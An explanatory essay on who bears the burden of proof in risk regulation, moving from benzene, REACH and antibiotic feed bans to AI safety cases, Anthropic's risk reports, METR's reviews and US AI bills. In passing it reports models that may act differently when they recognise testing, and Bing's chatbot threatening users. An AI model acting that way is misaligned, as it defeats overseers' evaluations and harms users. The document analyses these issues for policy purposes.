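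For example, Stevens wrote that a one in a billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water is clearly not significant, but that a reasonable person might well consider a one in a thousand chance of dying from regularly breathing petrol fumes significant. He did not require scientific certainty and allowed OSHA to make cautious assumptions. In dissent, Justice Thurgood Marshall objected that the decision placed the burden of medical uncertainty on workers.

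Marshall had a point about the standard of proof. Suppose there is a 40% chance that a chemical will kill one worker in a hundred and a 60% chance that it is harmless. The average risk is 1 in 250, four times the risk that Stevens thought might be significant. Yet a regulator who had to show that the risk more likely than not existed would lose the case.

In 1987 OSHA estimated that a working lifetime of exposure to benzene at 10 parts per million would cause about 95 extra leukaemia deaths per 1,000 workers, and it set the limit at 1 part per million again. William Nicholson and Philip Landrigan later estimated that the nine years of delay would cause between 30 and 490 deaths. The Supreme Court's decision pushed regulators to estimate risks, which helps them deal with the worst ones first. But the estimates take years to produce, and Legal Planet's *Everywhere and Forever All at Once* (2024)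 attributes much of today's chemical pollution to relying on risk assessment instead of precaution.

The European Union took a different approach with REACH, a regulation that came into force in 2007. Under its principle of "no data, no market", a company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a chemical a year must register it, with data about its properties, before selling it. The company must provide more data at 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes a year, and from 10 tonnes it must also assess the chemical's safety. Companies had to register chemicals already on the market in stages, with the last deadline in 2018.

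REACH moves the burden of production to companies but mostly leaves the burden of persuasion with authorities. A company can register a chemical without convincing anyone that the chemical is safe, and authorities who want to restrict it generally still have to show an unacceptable risk. The exception is a list of especially worrying substances, such as some that cause cancer. To keep using one of these, a company must show either that it controls the risk adequately, or that the benefits outweigh the risk and there is no suitable alternative.

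Tonnage is a convenient guide to how much testing a chemical needs, but a crude one, because a few hundred kilograms of a very poisonous chemical can pose a greater risk than 1,000 tonnes of a mild one. Companies also sometimes omit data the law requires, and German government scientists found such gaps in many registrations for the chemicals sold in the largest volumes.

### Between zero risk and a guess

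A regulator also needs to know how much evidence of harm it must have before it can restrict a product. A European court considered this question in 2002, in *Pfizer Animal Health v Council*. Farmers were feeding animals small doses of an antibiotic, virginiamycin, to make them grow faster. The EU banned this use in 1998, fearing that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and pass their resistance to bacteria that infect people. Its scientific committee on animal nutrition had not thought the evidence justified a ban, and Pfizer, which made the drug, sued.

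The court upheld the ban. It ruled that the EU could act before anyone had fully demonstrated the danger, but not on a purely hypothetical risk. It also ruled that the EU could not require zero risk, because scientists cannot prove that an antibiotic in animal feed will never cause harm.

Both sides can meet the standard set by this ruling. The manufacturer does not have to prove the impossible, and the regulator needs scientific evidence that the harm could happen, but not that it probably will. That is a much lighter burden than OSHA faced over benzene. But the judges gave no number, and many cases fall between conjecture and demonstrated danger, so the ruling is more useful for rejecting bad arguments on both sides than for deciding a close case.

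### Which mistake has been commoner?

Critics of precaution say that it leads regulators to restrict harmless things. *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007) tested this claim by examining 88 alleged examples, found through a literature search and interviews with experts. It counted a case as a regulatory false positive only if a government had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence gave "high confidence", meaning at least 67%, that the risk was not real. The table shows how it classified the cases, as listed in Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms*.

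| Classification | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence was still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones |
| People raised an alarm but no government acted | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics had looked at only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| The precaution could create another risk | 6 | Removing nitrites from cured meat |
| False positive | 4 | Saccharin |

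The other three false positives were a mass vaccination against swine flu, restrictions on irradiated food, and a plan to grow extra maize in case a crop disease returned. Hansen and colleagues conclude that fear of false positives is not a reasonable argument against the precautionary principle.

Their result depends heavily on the 32 unsettled cases. Of the 32 cases they classified as either real risks or false positives, 4 were false positives. If every unsettled suspicion also turned out to be groundless, the figure would be 36 out of 64. Some of the unsettled cases may stay that way because of the regulation, since a company has less reason to pay for studies of a product it can no longer sell.

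Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, also disputes the 28 risks classed as real. He thinks checking the record was an excellent idea, but argues that the criteria could label a risk "real" even if nobody had demonstrated harm. For example, he says that Hansen and colleagues treated regulators' deliberately pessimistic assumptions as true values. That would be the same mistake as reading a risk bound as an estimate.

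The 88 cases were not a random sample either. Most came from a handful of books and articles by people who wanted to show that regulators overreact. These critics presumably chose their strongest examples, so it is telling that so few held up. But the sample cannot show how often precautions in general are mistaken, because it contains only cases that became controversial. It would miss, for example, a useful product that a company quietly abandoned for fear of regulation.

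Hansen and Tickner go further and say that false positives are rare compared with false negatives. The evidence for this is weaker, because the false negatives they have in mind come from a 2001 report for which the European Environment Agency chose cases to illustrate warnings that governments had ignored. The agency did ask industry for examples of needless precautions and received none it considered suitable. Still, two collections assembled in different ways cannot show which kind of mistake is more common.

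It is not always clear what counts as a mistake. In 1976 a new strain of flu, similar to the one that killed tens of millions of people in 1918–19, infected soldiers at an American army base. The government set out to vaccinate the whole country and reached about 40 million people. The epidemic never came, and the vaccine seems to have caused a rare paralysing illness, Guillain-Barré syndrome, in roughly one person in every 100,000 to 200,000. Hansen and Tickner count this as a false positive, but they doubt the decision was wrong given what scientists knew. The risk may have been real even though the epidemic never came. The stronger criticism is that officials barely discussed the option of making the vaccine and storing it, to be used only if the flu reappeared.

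A fairer count would start with a random sample of old warnings, including those that governments ignored, and find out what became of each.

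## What must AI developers show about catastrophic risk, and to whom?

The FDA told the makers of diabetes drugs how large a risk they had to exclude and how to measure it. AI developers have mostly chosen their own limits for catastrophic risk and run their own tests. Until 2025 the leading companies usually reported that their models lacked the most dangerous abilities, and released the models without special protection against those dangers.

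### The argument from inability

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) calls this reasoning an "inability argument", meaning that the model is safe because it could not cause serious harm even if it tried. For biological weapons, the developer decides which ability would make a model dangerous, such as giving a novice substantial help with making a weapon, and sets that as the threshold. Experts then try to draw that ability out of the model. If they fail, the developer declares the ability ruled out.

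The argument needs several premises, and each can fail.

| Premise | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| A model below the threshold adds little risk | It may be no use to a novice but still help a trained biologist who is stuck on one step |
| The tests measure the dangerous ability | Answering exam questions about viruses is not the same as guiding somebody through laboratory work |
| The experts try as hard as an attacker would | A team with two weeks may miss what thousands of users find in a year |
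| The model does as well in tests as in use | Some models behave differently when they can tell that someone is testing them |
| The model will not gain the ability later | Better tools or further training may supply it after release |

If experts try to elicit a dangerous ability from a model and fail, this shows only that they did not find it. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the tests measure the right thing and, if they do, an 80% chance that the experts try hard enough. They then have a 64% chance of detecting the ability if it exists. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, a failed attempt gives a likelihood ratio of 2.6 in favor of the ability being absent. Someone who began with a 30% suspicion that the model was dangerous should lower it to 14%, which is still too high to call the danger "ruled out".

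A developer can replace some of the guesswork with measurement. It can train a copy of the model to hide an ability, ask a second team to find it, and count how often they succeed. It can also leave a margin for later improvements. In an example from Buhl and colleagues, the developer allows for a year of progress in prompting and tools, plus a certain amount of extra training, and has to make the case again once the model has used up that margin.

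### When developers could no longer rule it out

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections than any of its earlier models. Anthropic could no longer clearly rule out that the model could give dangerous help with biological weapons, though it had not concluded that it could. In one small trial, participants planning how to acquire such a weapon averaged 63% with the model's help and 25% with only the internet. Anthropic tightened security against theft of the model and added classifiers, programs that check conversations and block those about making biological weapons.

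OpenAI did much the same in July 2025 with ChatGPT Agent, a system that can browse websites and carry out tasks. The company had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it turned on the safeguards it had planned for a model that could.

Both companies had moved the burden of proof. They now needed evidence of safety to avoid the extra safeguards, which previously would have been triggered by evidence of danger. As with the solvent, changing the default changes the outcome when the evidence is inconclusive. The new default makes sense because filters are cheap compared with an attack. If they cost $50 million and would prevent an attack that did $50 billion of damage, a developer should skip them only if the chance of that attack is below 0.1%, and an inconclusive trial cannot show that the chance is that low.

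But the companies still released the models, so their null claim had to change from "the model could not help an attacker" to "the safeguards would stop anyone who tried to use the model for an attack." The new claim requires evidence about the safeguards, starting with whether they are switched on.

*Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) describes a lapse in safeguards that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026. For 11 months, from May 2025 to April 2026, the company's biological weapons classifiers did not run on any traffic through the platforms it uses to collect human feedback on its models. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms, and they generated about 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted them, in many cases without adequate screening. A setting meant only for internal use had turned off both blocking and logging, so the lack of alarms was not evidence of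 safety, because no dangerous conversation on those platforms could have raised one.

Anthropic later had another of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, check every message people had sent. Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from exercises in which testers were trying to provoke bad answers. This is better evidence than the earlier lack of reports because Anthropic has now looked for dangerous conversations, but how much better depends on how often Sonnet 5 misses them.

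### What a safety case adds

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Industries such as energy and transport used to rely on design rules, and a company met its obligations by following them. After a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that this gave companies little reason to ask whether the whole system was safe. A safety case requires the company to show that it is, and reviewers assume the system is unsafe until the argument succeeds. Wasil and colleagues' "affirmative safety" would make the same assumption the legal default for high-risk AI.

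Buhl and colleagues list four parts:

- **Objective.** What the developer is trying to show. In their example, it is that the chance of the model causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths is below 1 in 10 million a year.
- **Argument.** Why the objective follows from a set of narrower claims, such as that the model cannot help a novice make a weapon.
- **Evidence.** Test results, expert opinion and forecasts that support each claim.
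- **Scope.** The conditions under which the argument holds, including who can use the model and which safeguards are running.

A developer can follow its own safety policy exactly and still release a dangerous model if the policy's thresholds are wrong, so the safety case has to defend the thresholds as well. It also helps for the case to state its scope. If a case had said that it covered only traffic with working classifiers, readers could have seen that it didn't cover Anthropic's contractors.

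Writing an argument down does not strengthen the evidence for it. By the rule of three, it would take 30 million years without a disaster to support the limit in the example, and Kaur's calculations show that ordinary tests provide little evidence about rare harms. The case therefore has to rest mostly on reasoning about what the model can do. Critics also say that safety cases give false assurance, because the developer writing the case wants to release the model. Buhl and colleagues recommend independent reviewers, who could at least see which claim to challenge. They acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence on whether safety cases work, though most practitioners think they do.

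Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has much of this structure. The section on misalignment, meaning models with aims that conflict with their developer's, makes eight main claims and lists ways they might be wrong. For example, models may recognise when they are being tested more often than the company believes. One claim is that models are "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment that shows up everywhere and that nobody has noticed. Another is that Anthropic would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment existed.

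Phrases like these are hard to combine unless their author gives numbers for them. A reader who takes "very unlikely" as 1% and "somewhat likely" as 70% will put the chance of unnoticed and unchecked misalignment at 0.3%. One who takes them as 10% and 55% will put it at 4.5%, fifteen times as high. Neither figure accounts for whether such a model would try to do something catastrophic.

### Outside reviewers

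Anthropic publishes these reports under its policy for managing catastrophic risks, which Anthropic (2026) describes as voluntary. The company has asked METR to review parts of several of them. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence for it inadequate.

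Some of that evidence came from a survey about how people used the model. METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse. It also thought the answers were hard to trust, because its own research had shown that people are badly calibrated in such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only the report. It accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a major field of research. That lack of public reports is a good case of "I would have heard about it by now", because people would soon notice if a widely available model could do all the work in an entire field.

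The next dispute was about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The company's policy sets a threshold at the point where AI makes its models improve twice as fast. In August it told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. In that version, the company's central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

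An estimate of 1.97 does not show that the true figure is below 2 unless the estimate is extraordinarily precise. An equivalence test prevents the mistake of assuming that it does. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that the models Anthropic had in July posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought that the company might already have crossed its threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that most of the researchers involved, at both organisations, leaned towards thinking that it had not. So the public statement was probably true but more confident than the evidence allowed.

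METR's assessment that November put the recent pace at about twice the earlier one. Over 11 weeks, a small team examined internal data on released and unreleased models, computing power, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Lorica, the team was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. But the estimate falls to 1.4 times the earlier pace when the analysis includes other companies' models, and much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear right answers. METR also lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems and unreleased models.

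Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, and it said it redacted heavily because the material could help other developers move faster. That is a reasonable concern, since publishing ways to speed up AI research might add to the risk. But METR says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert who saw it might have reached a different conclusion.

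METR did have the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material, so readers at least know when something is missing. The terms were worse for another METR review, of the misalignment section of the August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Still, if a company has a veto, the absence of hostile reviews is little evidence of the company's safety, because the public might never see one. METR expects different terms in future.

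### A threshold met by expectation

On 9 November 2026 Anthropic published a system card, a document describing a model and its tests, for Claude Mythos 5.2. It said that the model had not met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day Anthropic said in a filing to American financial regulators that the company had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the first is about a single model and the second is about where the company's research is heading.

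The policy counts the threshold as met if the company will "observe or expect" as much progress in one year as it would normally see in two. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase, and the trend must look likely to lead to even greater acceleration. Counting expectations reduces the chance of a false negative, because tests measure finished models and can reveal a faster pace only after the research that produced it is over. Anthropic admitted in an earlier version of the filing that it had previously failed to notice a significant acceleration until afterwards.

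It also makes the claim harder to check. Anthropic does not specify in the filing which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when, and METR lists forecasts for future models among the material it could not share. Anthropic also had reasons to make the statement that had little to do with safety. It was about to sell shares to the public, rapid progress appeals to investors, and a company that fails to warn them of a risk can face lawsuits. These reasons matter because people usually suspect a company of playing down its risks, so they may find an admission like this more credible than a denial.

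Meeting the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop. Its policy calls for recording critical development work, using AI to look for suspicious behaviour by employees and AI systems, doing more security research, and testing models systematically for misalignment. The policy also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, which the company says it cannot commit to following alone. In legal terms, Anthropic has accepted a burden of production, since it must report its progress, but it has not accepted that it must persuade anyone before it continues.

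### The dispute over "evidence-based" policy

Governments could impose that burden, but many people think governments should wait for better evidence of harm. This argument became prominent in 2024, when California's legislature passed SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to take precautions against catastrophes such as mass casualties, and let the state sue developers that did not.

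*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collects the objections. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress from California wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that there was "little scientific evidence" of advanced models causing such harm. Newsom vetoed the bill, saying the state's approach must rest on "empirical evidence and science". He also complained that the bill singled out large models without considering how people used them. Martin Casado, of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued that governments should keep existing rules until they understood AI's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to that of other computer systems.

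Two years of public chatbots were too short a record to learn much about the risk of catastrophe, although Lofgren was right that nobody had observed one. Casper and colleagues make a similar point about the space shuttle *Challenger*, which flew successfully nine times before it exploded. By the usual 95% standard, nine successes rule out only a risk above 28% per flight. Casado's request for the marginal risk is more reasonable, since a rule about AI should address dangers that AI adds to. But it doesn't settle who will measure that risk, or what governments should do until then.

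Casper and colleagues argue that a high standard of proof can stop governments from obtaining evidence, because companies decide what to disclose and researchers find some harms much easier to measure than others. In 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users. The company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong, so outside researchers could not learn from the failure. Regulators may never get evidence of danger if they must already have it before they can require such reports.

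They also argue that industries have used calls for more research as a delaying tactic. They print a cancer doctor's 1965 testimony to Congress about tobacco next to Lofgren's letter and invite readers to guess which is which. The resemblance is striking but proves little, because people would also ask for more evidence if the alarm were false. But such calls have sometimes been insincere, so there is reason to ask what research their supporters would accept and who would pay for it.

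Casper and colleagues mainly criticize a 2024 article, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, by Rishi Bommasani and 16 others. Bommasani and his co-authors say that risks should meet a high evidentiary standard before governments adopt "highly committal" policies. They propose four milestones: a taxonomy of the ways AI could cause harm, research on the marginal risk of each, a taxonomy of possible policies, and a plan that matches policies to conditions. Casper and colleagues find these milestones easy to agree with but too vague for anyone to tell when they had been reached. They also found that five of the 17 authors had ties to companies that regulation might affect, and that the article did not list these ties. Bommasani and his co-authors later added a note that some affiliations were missing, but did not say which. The complaint about disclosure is fair, but it does not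 make the article's argument wrong.

The two groups disagree less than this suggests. Bommasani and his co-authors apply their high standard of evidence only to drastic measures, and they also call for incident reporting and more monitoring. Casper and colleagues propose 15 goals for regulation, all meant to help people identify, study and debate the risks. They distinguish rules about process, such as requirements to document and report, from rules about substance, which limit what a company may build or sell. A reporting requirement imposes a small enough burden that weak evidence can justify it. The two groups still disagree about limits on release, where wrongly allowing or wrongly blocking a release could do serious harm.

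The *International AI Safety Report*, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs, calls this problem the "evidence dilemma". According to its 2026 edition, AI is improving quickly while evidence about its risks is slow to appear and difficult to assess. Governments that act early may lock in rules that do not work, and those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. Casper and colleagues' best point is that governments affect how quickly evidence arrives, so they can make the dilemma less severe by requiring companies to look for problems and report them.

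### Who must show what in law

American states have mostly started by requiring disclosure. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the laws that California, New York and Illinois have passed on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. California's SB 53, which Newsom signed a year after his veto, has been in force since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, including unjustified claims that there is none. The state can fine a company that breaks its own framework, which gives some legal force to promises that were once voluntary but may also encourage companies to promise less.

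New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers only 72 hours to report incidents. Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028. None of these disclosure duties requires a developer to prove that a model is safe before releasing it.

Disclosure can still make claims that a risk is absent more credible. Suppose that a model has a flaw that would certainly cause a serious incident within a year. If companies voluntarily reveal half of such incidents, a year without a report is twice as likely without the flaw as with it, which lowers a 30% suspicion of the flaw to 18%. If a law raises the share revealed to 90%, a year without a report is ten times as likely without the flaw, and the suspicion falls from 30% to 4%. These figures assume that the company notices the incident, which it might not if somebody has switched off the logging. In *Trust but Verify*,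 Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue that how California carries out its law will affect how other governments regulate AI.

The proposals in Congress would go further, and they differ most in who has to act first when a model may be dangerous.

| Law or proposal | Who must show what | If they fail to show it |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Developers must disclose their safety frameworks and serious incidents | The state can fine the developer |
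| Bill that Anthropic circulated | The government must show a court that a catastrophic risk is imminent | The model stays available |
| Senate negotiators' draft | The government must judge a model unsafe, and the developer can challenge this in court | The developer can release the model |
| MONITOR Act | The developer must obtain approval before release | The developer cannot release the model |

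*Politico* published Anthropic's bill on 16 October 2026. According to The Next Web that month, safety advocates thought it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. It would also override some state laws, though Anthropic said that provision was not worded precisely enough and that the company would rewrite it.

The court test sets a very high standard of proof. Suppose evaluators think there is a 2% chance that a new model will enable an attack that kills a million people. The expected toll is 20,000 deaths, but a court would be unlikely to call the catastrophe imminent. The government would also need evidence held by the developer. However, the test would prevent officials from blocking a model on a hunch or for political reasons, and Kapoor and Narayanan would welcome the requirement for justification.

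*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft under which the government could block a model first and leave the company to go to court. The negotiators, who include the Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, also wanted a duty of care that would require developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophes. As of September, they had not published a text and were still discussing how much power the government should have.

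Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would put the burden of proof on developers. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) argues that Congress failed to regulate social media and should not repeat the mistake by letting AI companies regulate themselves. If a model needs approval, uncertainty about its safety keeps it off the market, which makes sense if a release could cause irreversible harm. But how many models are blocked depends on the standard of proof. A regulator who demanded near-certainty would block almost every advanced model, while one who accepted any well-written safety case would block hardly any.

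According to the newsletter Transformer, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals by 4 December 2026, none of which had become law. The other two are Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The SAFE AI Act would also place government evaluators inside AI companies, although most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Those evaluators could see evidence that the public cannot. A regulator who had read only Anthropic's public August report would have learned that the acceleration was below a factor of two, but not how close it was to that limit or how unsure the company was about it.
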